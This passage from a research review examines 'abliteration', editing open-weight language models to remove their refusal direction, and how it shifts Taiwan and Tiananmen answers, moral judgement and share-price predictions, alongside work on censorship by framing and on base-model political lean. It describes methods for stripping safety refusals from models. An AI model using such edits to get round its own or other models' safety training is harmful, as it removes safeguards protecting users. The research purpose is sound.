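Changing the question often moved the answers as much as editing the model did, or more. The following changes in Index S are all for the 16 sovereignty pairs:

| Change | Bolt | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | +0.03 to +0.06 | +0.21 to +0.34 |
| Traditional instead of Simplified characters (original model) | +0.53 | +0.29 |
| Naming the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" (original model) | +0.12 to +0.19 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
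| Four-sentence system prompt (abliterated model) | not tested | +0.73 to +1.10 |

Script matters far more than abliteration in Bolt. The original Bolt gave "Taiwan is part of the PRC" a P(yes) of 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. In Qwen, the two effects are about the same size, although Ko concludes that script matters far more in both families. After abliteration, the script gap was still 0.51 in Bolt and 0.35 in Qwen.

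A likely reason for the gap is that most Simplified Chinese writing about Taiwan comes from the PRC. Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text used for training models. Among those that mentioned Taiwan, 14.5% of the Simplified documents contained a term typical of PRC usage, such as "Taiwan authorities", compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because FineWeb-2 is not the training data of either model and most of the documents contained no such term.

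To test the effect of names, Ko rewrote the sovereignty pairs, using "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" as the subject where possible and giving the PRC's full name. Every model's score rose in every script. When the claim was that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the PRC, the abliterated Qwen's P(yes) stayed high in Simplified characters (0.80) but was much lower in English (0.09) and in Traditional characters (0.33). The model therefore affirms Beijing's claim in all three scripts only when the question uses "Taiwan" alone.

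The model's answers did not match Taipei's view under the new name either. Asked directly whether the ROC (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, the abliterated Qwen gave "yes" a probability of at most 0.12 in any script. Ko suggests that PRC texts often say Taiwan is part of China but rarely say the same of the ROC, because in the PRC's view the ROC no longer exists. The ROC's name may also signal a Taiwanese source, as Traditional characters do.

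The system prompt brought the abliterated Qwen close to +1 in every script and reduced its script gap to 0.02. Scores on 1989 rose to between +0.82 and +0.90 even though the prompt contained nothing about that topic, so the model did more than repeat the prompt's sentences. Because Ko did not try the prompt on the original Qwen, it is unclear whether removing refusals made the model easier to instruct.

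Ko also tried to remove the script gap in the abliterated Bolt by calculating the average difference between the model's internal states for Traditional and Simplified versions of the same prompts, then adding that difference while the model answered. At ordinary strengths, the Simplified score on held-out pairs changed by no more than 0.03, and at a very high strength the model began to fail the control questions. A signal based on the contrast between ROC-side and PRC-side answers worked slightly better. Adding it raised scores on eight new pairs by 0.04 to 0.06, and reversing it lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11. Bolt's stance on Taiwan was much harder to shift with a single signal than refusal usually is, though Ko did not try writing these changes into the weights.

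### Why the two families may differ

The simplest explanation is that the two parent models differed in the behaviors that abliteration could remove. The original Bolt refused only one of its 243 open questions, so there were almost no political refusals to suppress. The original Qwen conveyed part of Beijing's line through refusals, a stock opening and a switch to Simplified characters. If its developer trained these behaviors together with ordinary safety refusals, they may depend on the same internal signal and weaken when abliteration removes it. Claims the model makes in ordinary answers would not depend on that signal, so they would remain.

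This explanation fits the open answers better than the yes/no scores. A bare "yes" has no stock opening, and the original Qwen was already answering the yes/no prompts, yet its answers still shifted when refusals were removed. The refusal signal in Qwen may also have pushed the model towards the official answer whenever a topic was sensitive, but Ko's data are not enough to confirm this.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared two signals inside several open-weight models, one distinguishing questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party from matched controls and the other distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In the Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Yi models the signals were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of around 0.05 in the middle layers (1 means the same signal and 0 means no overlap). In GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu,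 the similarity reached 0.93 in the early layers with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 with a broader set. An edit aimed at safety refusals could therefore change political answers in some models but not others.

Frank also suppressed the safety signal while models answered political questions, which is close to a temporary abliteration. In a panel of models that excluded Qwen3-8B, human coders judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the signal was suppressed and 14 after. Evasive answers fell from six to five. Frank writes in the discussion that suppressing the signal removed political censorship in Qwen3-8B, but the coded results do not match this. Of 48 answers, 35% were still refusals, 23% were evasions and none were fully accurate. These small samples support Ko's main point that a model can lose its safety signal and keep much of its political behaviour.

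Suppressing the political signal itself raised the number of accurate answers in the panel only from 15 to 17 of 32. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In that model, the signal for political sensitivity seems to overlap with knowledge of the events.

### Refusal, omission, deflection and framing

A study that counts only refusals would record the abliterated Qwen as uncensored. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, defining political censorship as a type of refusal and excluding omission and selective framing.

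Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use a wider definition. They call refusals, error messages and canned replies "hard censorship", and omissions of things that most other models mention "soft censorship". They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the official UN languages that each model supports. Models typically showed one kind of censorship but rarely both, so a model with few refusals may still omit a great deal. This method would miss a fact that most models leave out, because it compares each model with the majority.

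Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, scored refusal separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that advances the Chinese government's account of a subject. Calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre is an example. They tested nine open-weight models that accept images, including four successive Qwen releases:

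| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Framing rose nearly sevenfold while refusals fell by about half. The models also differ in size and, in the last case, architecture, so the table doesn't show that Alibaba deliberately replaced refusals with framing. The AI judge that assigned the labels found fewer than half of the cases of framing that a majority of three human experts identified in a sample of 200 answers, so the true rates of framing are probably higher. The experts agreed much less about framing than about refusal.

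Text models show a similar pattern. On 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, Frank recorded one refusal from Qwen2.5-7B, four from Qwen3-8B and none from two Qwen3.5 models. An AI judge rated the remaining answers for pro-Beijing slant on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.33 for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.83 for Qwen3-8B and 5.00 for the Qwen3.5 models. These ratings are rough, because in a related task a human reader agreed with the same judge on only 14 of the 43 answers it labelled politically evasive. But human reviewers also found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers, so the judge's errors don't fully explain the slant.

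The newer Qwen models still refuse some questions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Ko tested, was released after all of these and refused most questions about 1989. Its developer seems to use both methods, depending on the topic.

Language affects how a model avoids a question. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful political activities such as organising a petition, changing only the place names and the term for the government. In English, four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. American models also refused more when the setting was China (22.9% against 0%). When asked in Chinese, the Chinese-developed models deflected in 23% of their answers, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only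 explicit refusals in Chinese would therefore overestimate how often these models help.

Abliteration may leave deflection in place. After abliteration, Bolt still avoided questions about independence with the same sentence about NVIDIA researchers. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), by contrast, a Qwen3-Next model gave a balanced answer about young people's political opinions after its refusals were suppressed.

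Framing is hard to count automatically. Ko applied the keyword rules of two existing Taiwan benchmarks, one of them Ko's own, to the open answers. Of the original Qwen's 211 answers that failed these rules, 206 did assert Beijing's position, but only 25 of the original Bolt's 89 failures did. Many of Bolt's other 64 only reported the PRC's claim or denied it.

### How far the result reaches

Ko's study covers only two pairs of models, so it can't show how often abliteration changes a model's stance. The evidence about removing refusals comes almost entirely from Qwen, because the original Bolt hardly refused anything. The maker of the edited Bolt also reports that compression left only about half of the intended change in 28 of the edited blocks, so a full edit might have changed Bolt's answers more.

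The two Qwen models differ in compression as well as in the refusal signal, because the maker of the derivative stored 89 of the 144 edited blocks at a higher precision than in the original. Some of the change in Qwen's scores could come from the extra precision. A copy of the original with the same blocks at the higher precision would separate the two effects, but Ko had no such copy. Ko also didn't test an edit that removed an unrelated signal. Frank ran that kind of control, suppressing signals for sentiment and formality and a random one, and found little effect on political refusals.

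Compression to 2 bits may itself have changed the answers of all four models. People who run these files get the behaviour Ko measured, but the full-precision models could respond differently to the same edit.

Index S also mixes facts with opinions. It gives equal weight to the date of Taiwan's national day and the question of who should decide Taiwan's future, so a higher score can reflect better factual answers as well as a different stance. Negated statements add some noise. For example, in Traditional Chinese, the original Bolt rejected both "Taiwan is part of the PRC" and "Taiwan is not part of the PRC".

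Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, chose or wrote the statements and says openly that the ROC side reflects Ko's own position. This matters more for where a model falls on the scale than for the change between parent and derivative, because both answered the same statements and swapping the two sides would reverse the sign of the change but not its size. A different selection of statements could still have produced a larger or smaller change.

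An AI agent running mainly on Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the experiments and drafted the paper under Ko's direction. Ko has prepared 324 of the open answers for people to code blind, but nobody has coded them yet. The findings about vocabulary and tone therefore rest on phrase counts and a reading of the matches. The yes/no results do not depend on the coding.

Taiwan's status is also an unusual test case, because Chinese law restricts what developers' public services may say about national unity. There is no known matched-pair test of abliterated models on abortion, immigration or taxation, though one may exist. Developers may have trained models not to take sides on those topics, and Ko's results do not show whether abliteration would make such models take sides or what positions they would then express.

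## Moral judgement and decision style after refusals are removed

Chinese developers are under legal pressure to train particular answers to questions like Ko's about Taiwan and Tiananmen. Two other experiments from 2026 looked for side effects of removing refusals where no such pressure exists. One measured moral judgement, which barely changed in two models and got worse in a third. In the other, models predicted share prices, which the original models never refused to do, and the abliterated versions were more optimistic.

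### Directions and subspaces in a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the list has 4,096 entries, so each list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. To find a direction for moral content, a researcher runs the model on sentences with a moral element and on similar sentences without one, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. One sentence might describe a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and its partner a driver who slows down behind a cyclist and waits for the light to change. A subspace is everything that can be reached by combining several directions, just as two arrows lying on a table define the whole table top.

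Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, built a moral subspace from three directions, each based on a different collection of moral texts (stories about everyday choices, fables, and short statements about conduct). The refusal signal that abliteration removes is also a direction. It runs from the model's average activation on requests it answers to its average activation on requests it refuses.

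Reblitz-Richardson used Olmo 3's published checkpoints to see when the moral subspace and the refusal direction formed. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining, and the similarity later reached 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and the later stages of post-training did not rotate it further. The refusal direction formed mostly during post-training. The base model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the direction that separates them has a similarity of only 0.155 with the finished assistant's refusal direction. That is still above 0.070, which random directions with matching statistics rarely exceed, so the base model contains a weak forerunner of the refusal direction.

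In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and also conclude that moral structure emerges in pretraining. But they describe post-training as "selectively" rewiring that structure, which is a less uniform change than the single rotation in Olmo 3.

In the finished Olmo 3 assistant, the refusal direction barely overlaps with the moral subspace. The overlap is 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the direction lies entirely within the subspace). This is weaker evidence that refusal and moral judgement are separate because the directions were measured at different places in the text. Reblitz-Richardson measured the refusal direction at the last position before the reply, where the activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and the moral directions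 across the text of each example. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the architecture makes a low overlap more likely between directions measured at such different places. Suppressing the refusal direction and retesting the model is more informative.

### Moral judgement before and after the edit

Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of three instruction-tuned models to suppress the refusal direction. Before and after the edit, each model answered 48 forced-choice questions about moral scenarios, which Reblitz-Richardson scored for accuracy. In a first test of Olmo 3, refusals of harmful and borderline requests fell from 25% to zero. Moral accuracy was 0.73 against 0.75, a difference of one scenario. The results for all three models come from another run, which used a different set of harmful requests:

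| Model | Refusal rate | Moral accuracy | Correct scenarios (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.575 → 0.000 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 36 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.875 → 0.812 | 42 → 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 | 36 → 29 |

The changes in Olmo and Qwen were no larger than those produced by removing random directions, but a test with only 48 scenarios could easily miss a modest effect. Total accuracy also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Olmo's gain of two correct answers could have come from correcting two answers, or from correcting seven and getting five wrong that it had previously got right.

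A larger test of Olmo 3, with 120 moral questions, also found no measurable effect on accuracy, although it used a different edit. Reblitz-Richardson temporarily suppressed the refusal direction at a single layer while the model generated its replies. Moral accuracy was within 0.007 of the accuracy after random edits. The edit unexpectedly raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 78%, because the model refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered only 17 that it had previously refused. In the smaller test, suppressing the same signal in a different way had reduced refusals.

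That test also gave some evidence of a link between refusal and moral judgement. When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed a direction that separates approving from disapproving judgements, refusals rose from 62% to 74%. All 12 changes were from answering to refusing. The paper leaves open whether the model's refusals had depended on its moral judgement or whether this direction only lies close to the refusal mechanism.

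Llama is the clear exception. After the edit, it judged seven fewer moral scenarios correctly, even though the edit removed only about half of its refusals. Random edits of the same size left accuracy at 0.747 on average, so general damage from editing is an unlikely explanation. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit at half strength, Llama judged four fewer scenarios correctly while its refusal rate was still 0.90, so the loss of accuracy can't be a by-product of greater compliance.

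To find out why Llama differed, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Copying activations from one request's run into the other's changes how strongly the model leans towards refusing. The researcher then copied only the part of the activations within a moral subspace and calculated how much of the full effect it reproduced. At layer 12, it reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement in Llama, compared with 43% and 53% in Olmo.

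Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on much of the moral information the model uses to judge right and wrong, so an edit aimed at one damages the other. Refusal in Olmo depends mainly on a narrower signal for harm. In the main Olmo test, at layer 16, widening the moral subspace from 3 to 16 dimensions raised the reproduced effect on judgement from 46% to 66%, while the effect on refusal stayed at about a quarter. However, this contrast within Olmo is not statistically secure, because with 42 pairs of requests the interval for the difference between refusal and judgement includes zero. By the paper's estimate, settling it would take about 140 pairs. The result for Qwen, based on 19 pairs, was inconclusive.

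Some models don't have a single refusal direction to remove. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the best single direction reversed only 4% of refusals while keeping the output coherent. Another direction stopped 88% of them, but only by making the output incoherent. These experiments don't show how removing the model's refusals by other means would affect its moral judgement.

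### What near-perfect probe accuracy can show

Reblitz-Richardson also tested all three models with probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell two kinds of text apart using only the model's activations. The probes for moral content were 100% accurate before and after the weight edit, even in Llama, whose moral judgement had got worse. The probes evidently measure something other than the ability to judge a scenario correctly.

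The training examples help explain this. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier that uses only which words occur, without a language model, gets 86% of such sentences right. In a small Olmo 2 model, probe accuracy reached about 95% within the first 4,000 steps of pretraining and then barely changed. Reblitz-Richardson also fine-tuned separate copies of an early checkpoint of that model on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong", and on the writings of Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in every case. Since it was nearly the same after training on moral rules as after training on natural history, probe accuracy is unlikely to reveal a change of opinion.

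The models do represent more than loaded words. Reblitz-Richardson wrote harder pairs in which the moral meaning depends on context, such as a woman who lies to her parents to protect her brother and one who lies to humiliate him. A probe trained on three types of these pairs was 85% accurate on a fourth type, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the words.

Even so, recognising a moral issue is different from taking a side on it. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), probes detected dilemmas such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The paper concludes that the models represent the tension between the two values, "not a pre-resolved judgment". It also warns that the probes' perfect scores for single values come from 8 to 16 test sentences each. A perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true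 accuracy as low as 79%.

Two models with opposite views on legal abortion would both pass a test of whether they recognise abortion as a moral issue, just as two people with those views would. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that an internal representation should be treated as belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent with the model's other representations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. A probe for moral content tests accuracy at most, and a disputed question has no agreed answer to check accuracy against.

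Olmo 3 also does poorly on the requirement of use, at least for refusal, because recognising the moral content of a borderline request made almost no difference to whether it complied. Before any edit, it complied 77% of the time when its activations showed that it recognised the moral content and 73% of the time when they did not.

The 48 scenarios are closer to an opinion survey than the probes are, because the model has to choose an answer. But scoring them for accuracy requires each to have a correct answer. The results therefore suggest that Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 can still judge fairly clear cases after their refusals are removed. They don't show whether either model would still give the same answer on euthanasia or immigration.

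All of the evidence about edited models in this line of work comes from one researcher's programme, that of Reblitz-Richardson. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six ways that measurements of a model's internals can go wrong and return a plausible number instead of an error. It also notes that others have yet to replicate the work.

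### Share-price predictions with nothing to refuse

The share-price experiment, published in July 2026, avoided missing answers by using a task that models have no reason to refuse. It tested two official instruction-tuned models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, and an abliterated build of each, both made by the same person. Every week for 18 weeks, each model predicted whether the share price of each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 overall. The original models never refused.

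The author replayed the same analysts' briefs, transcripts of debates about each stock, and Polish-language prompt to all four models. All four ran uncompressed on the same software. The author chose the task because almost nobody can reliably predict a single stock's movement over one week, so a consistent difference between two models reflects an inclination rather than skill.

The abliterated Gemma was 12.2 percentage points more optimistic than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero. The author calculated them by resampling whole weeks, since stocks tend to move together and 60 predictions from one week are not 60 independent observations. A rising market doesn't explain the result, because each original model and its derivative saw the same market, and the gap appeared in falling weeks as well:

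| Model | Increase in optimism, rising weeks | Increase in optimism, falling weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | +13.8 points | +9.0 points |
| Qwen3 30B | +5.9 points | +10.3 points |

Both abliterated models also wrote longer justifications for their predictions. When prompted to criticise their own decisions, they used fewer words expressing uncertainty. These two findings are exploratory, whereas the author registered the prediction about optimism before the main analysis.

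The abliterated Gemma reported lower numerical confidence than its parent, while the abliterated Qwen reported higher. The abliterated Gemma also used fewer words of doubt, so a tester who looked only at its numbers or only at its wording would misjudge the other. Two further measures, including the model's estimate of how likely it was to be wrong, hardly varied and were of no use.

The edit did not make the models better investors. The abliterated Gemma appeared to do better than the original only because optimism helps when prices rise, and it did worse in weeks when prices fell. The edit also did not make the models obviously worse at following instructions, since every model returned all of its answers in the required format.

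The author argues that these shifts can't be views that refusals had been hiding, because the original models were not refusing anything. This rules out the simplest version of that idea, but refusal training might also make a model more cautious in the answers it does give, and removing the refusal signal could then remove some of that caution. The author replies that this should make every model more confident, which did not happen. That is a good argument about confidence, but optimism rose in both models, so the edit may still have removed a general caution.

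The author acknowledges that the models may simply have become more positive or agreeable in general. This would fit the results for the abliterated Bolt in Ko's study, which answered yes more often to both sides of the Taiwan dispute. A test unrelated to finance could separate optimism about stocks from a general lean towards positive answers.

All the comparisons were between an original model and its abliterated build. The experiment had no third build with an unrelated signal removed, so it can't show whether the shifts come from losing the refusal signal or from any edit to the weights.

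### Template and compression faults in community builds

In a pilot of the share-price experiment, low-confidence predictions largely disappeared after abliteration, but the original and abliterated files had been compressed with different tools. When the author repeated the comparison with uncompressed files, the abliterated Gemma expressed more doubt than its parent. Only the drop in uncertain vocabulary was in the same direction as in the pilot.

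Compression can plausibly cause a false finding of this kind because it affects some behaviours much more than others. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) compared compressed models with their originals on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Storing Gemma 3 12B at 4 bits per parameter lowered its accuracy by only 0.33 points, compared with 4.51 points for the 1B version. But changes in biased answers did not track changes in accuracy, and a model's responses could change substantially while its accuracy stayed similar. Written answers vary even more, and *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that compressed models kept only about 30–50% of the sequential content of the original's responses. A compressed derivative that passes a general benchmark may therefore still answer an opinion question differently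 from its uncompressed parent, whether or not its refusals have been altered. Ko's Qwen pair has a milder form of this problem, since the abliterated file stored some blocks at higher precision.

The other fault involved the chat template, a small file that converts a conversation into the exact text the model receives, with markers showing where the instructions end and the user's message begins. A model learns one format in training and can behave differently if it receives another. Each repository on the hub has its own copy of the template, and a derivative's copy can become outdated. In the share-price experiment, the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled the system prompt without producing an error. The author noticed because the logged token count did not match the intended prompt. They discarded that model's answers and collected them again with the original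 model's template.

Templates can differ even among official releases. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used four sizes of one model family and found that only the two larger sizes added an empty reasoning section before each reply. The researchers kept each size's own template, because a different one would have given the model a format it wasn't trained on. They used the same template for the trained and untrained versions of each model, so the difference between sizes could not affect that comparison. They also converted every prompt into tokens and back to check what the model had received.

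When a study of opinions compares derivatives downloaded from the hub with their parent models, a garbled system prompt or a different compression tool can produce a consistent, statistically significant difference that looks like a change in the model's views. Asking thousands more questions would not remove this error and would make the false result look more certain.

### How moral judgement can be stable while decisions shift

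The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the moral scenarios have accepted answers and the share-price predictions are close calls. An edit that nudges a model towards a positive answer can change many close calls without changing its answers to clear questions. Suppose the edit multiplies the odds of one answer by 1.5. A probability of 0.95 rises to 0.97, which a test of accuracy would probably not detect. A probability of 0.52 rises to 0.62, a shift of ten percentage points over thousands of predictions.

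A third result also suggests that abliteration can change some abilities and leave others alone, so general benchmarks alone can miss its effects. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that abliteration moved scores on three general benchmarks by no more than one point but lowered the score by 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

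On this account, abliteration should be less likely to change a political opinion that a model holds firmly than one on which it was almost evenly divided. The reversed answer about Taiwan in Ko's pilot fits this prediction, since the original Bolt was close to even on that question. But the account doesn't explain why Llama got worse at the moral scenarios, or why the same kind of edit raised confidence in one model and lowered it in another. The direction of a change seems to depend on the parent model, so a result from one model family is weak evidence about another.

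The two tests used different models. The moral scenarios used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that a researcher had edited, while the share-price predictions came from larger models that a member of the public had edited by a procedure that is not fully documented. If someone else had abliterated the same Gemma model, the shift in optimism might have been smaller or absent. The share-price results also come from one task in one language, with one set of decoding settings and a market that mostly rose. The models were also playing an assigned role. These results are good evidence that removing refusals can change how a model makes decisions, but they can't be converted into points on a political scale.

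## Base models compared with the assistants built from them

A derivative gets most of its opinions from its parent, which is usually an assistant, and assistants score left of centre on most tests. Researchers have compared assistants with their base models to find out whether this lean comes from pretraining or from the later assistant training.

### Base models that score near the centre

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, and then to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On the Political Compass Test, the conversational models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. The base models scored close to the centre on most of the tests, and their scores were hard to tell apart from those produced by random answers.

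Rozado ended each question with a phrase such as "I select the answer:" to push the models to choose one of the options. Even so, 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, compared with 11% for the conversational models. Without the closing phrase, and with some other settings changed, the base models' figure rose to 60%. Their usable replies were also hard to interpret. A language model assigned each reply to one of the permitted answers, and its choices matched Rozado's for 93% of a sample of the conversational models' replies but only 56% of a sample of the base models' replies.

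Rozado therefore called the base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". Even politically neutral fine-tuning could reveal a lean acquired in pretraining, by teaching the model to answer questions. Rozado also trained versions of GPT-3.5 to lean left or right, which shows that fine-tuning can create a lean but not that ordinary assistant training does.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, designed a measure that handles unreliable answers better. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a well-documented academic survey of attitudes in many countries. GPT-4 then wrote two more versions of each statement, one with the same meaning and one taking the opposite political side. The researchers paired all three versions with each of ten instructions and ran every pairing three times, so each of the 11 models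 gave 8,010 replies.

For the statements on one side of politics, they counted how often a model agreed (A), disagreed (D) or stayed neutral (N), and calculated

Bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N).

The model's overall score is

(bias on right-wing statements − bias on left-wing statements) / 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model with a bias of 0.5 on left-wing statements and −0.3 on right-wing ones would score (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4. Yes-saying cancels out, as it does in Ko's paired statements.

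The study included four base models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families, the assistant version of each, a larger Falcon assistant, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The base models all scored around zero. In all three open-weight families, the assistants scored further left than the base models, but the most left-leaning model in the study was about halfway to the left extreme.

The base models' scores had much wider confidence intervals than the assistants'. Faulborn and colleagues used a classifier to label each reply and discarded about a third of all replies because the classifier was less than 90% confident. Many of the base models' replies fell below that threshold or had nothing to do with the statement. Even where the base models' scores averaged near zero, they varied widely with the wording of the instruction. The smaller Llama base model looked moderately left-wing after "Give your opinion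 on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing after "Please respond to the provided statement", while its assistant version leaned left after both. A base model that scores near zero may therefore have no lean, or one too small to detect when wording has such large effects.

### Two later comparisons

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, make the strongest case that assistant training produces the political lean. They asked three base models and their assistant versions policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. They then placed the models on the main left-right dimension of the voters' answers. Strong Democrats average −3.06 on the 2022 scale.

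Most of the base-model scores were within about a point of those of voters who identify with neither party. The exception was the Llama base model, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. All three assistants scored close to strong Democrats in both years. These are the sizes of the leftward shifts from base model to assistant:

| Model | 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
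|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

Aldahoul and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, "Support" first and "Oppose" first. They excluded the base version of a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. The other three base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. That rules out a strong bias toward either position, but a model that answered "Support" to everything would also be consistent across orders. Such a model would look centrist if "Support" was the liberal answer to about half of the questions.

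They also found that the assistants' answers were more consistently partisan than the base models'. They scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, and measured consistency by the variance of a model's answers. With only two possible values, the variance equals 1 minus the square of the average, so it falls as the average moves away from zero. The greater consistency is therefore another measure of the leftward shift and adds no new evidence.

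Yes-saying is an even bigger problem in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), which gave 12 scales of political attitudes to Llama 3.1 8B and its assistant version. The assistant was 11% more liberal on average, but the scales for sexism and right-wing authoritarianism account for all of that difference. Without those two scales, the assistant was about 1% more conservative.

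On the authoritarianism scale, agreeing with any of the eight statements counts as authoritarian, and the base model scored 68 out of 72. On the sexism scale, it strongly agreed with all five statements, including both "There is no particular need for men to protect and cherish women" and "Every man ought to have a woman whom he adores". On a scale about social hierarchy, where half the statements favour hierarchy and half oppose it, the base model scored 26 and the assistant 25. Comparing these two models therefore gives weak evidence that assistant training changed the model's politics, since most of the measured change could come from the base model's tendency to agree.

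The Pew scale, which offers ten pairs of opposed statements, has a different weakness. Both versions of Llama got the most liberal score possible, but Neuman and colleagues list the liberal statement second in every pair, so a model that always chose the second option would get the same score.

Neuman and colleagues asked seven assistants to estimate how much fine-tuning had affected their own answers. The average estimate was also 11%, which the researchers treat as confirmation. But they concede that the models have no record of how each stage of training influenced them, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

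### Political content in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found evidence that models' political views originate earlier in training. They tested Olmo 3 7B at several stages of training on 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. They presented each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversal, with 12 different instructions. The models answered every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. From these answers, they calculated each model's support for eight broad policies on a scale from −1 (always opposed) to +1 (always in favour).

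The base model of Olmo 3 leaned the same way on policy as its later versions. They all supported a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, for example, and opposed free-market economics and restrictive migration. The base model's positions were weaker, and two of the eight were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The base version of Falcon 2 showed a similar pattern. Pythia, a base model with no assistant version, was a partial exception. It had no clear position on four policies and slightly favoured restrictive migration, although many of its answers were invalid.

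Ceron and colleagues also sampled the models' training data and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, first phase of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, second phase of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
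| Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

The fine-tuning data contained less political material than the pretraining data but was much more one-sided. The data for the earlier Olmo 2 had a similar skew. In the pretraining sample, 588 documents opposed restrictive migration and 413 supported it, compared with 87 and 17 in the fine-tuning sample.

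On a test set of news articles, the classifiers missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. Ceron and colleagues also checked the result by counting documents from known news outlets, and left-leaning outlets again dominated. That check isn't fully independent, because it covered only documents that the classifiers had marked as left or right.

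The models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data, at 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its first-phase data and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the link already forms during pretraining. But each correlation covers only eight policies, and the pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.93 or more, so Olmo 3 would probably match Falcon's data almost as well as its own. The correlation also ignores how strong a position is, so a model with very weak views can match its data as closely as one with strong views.

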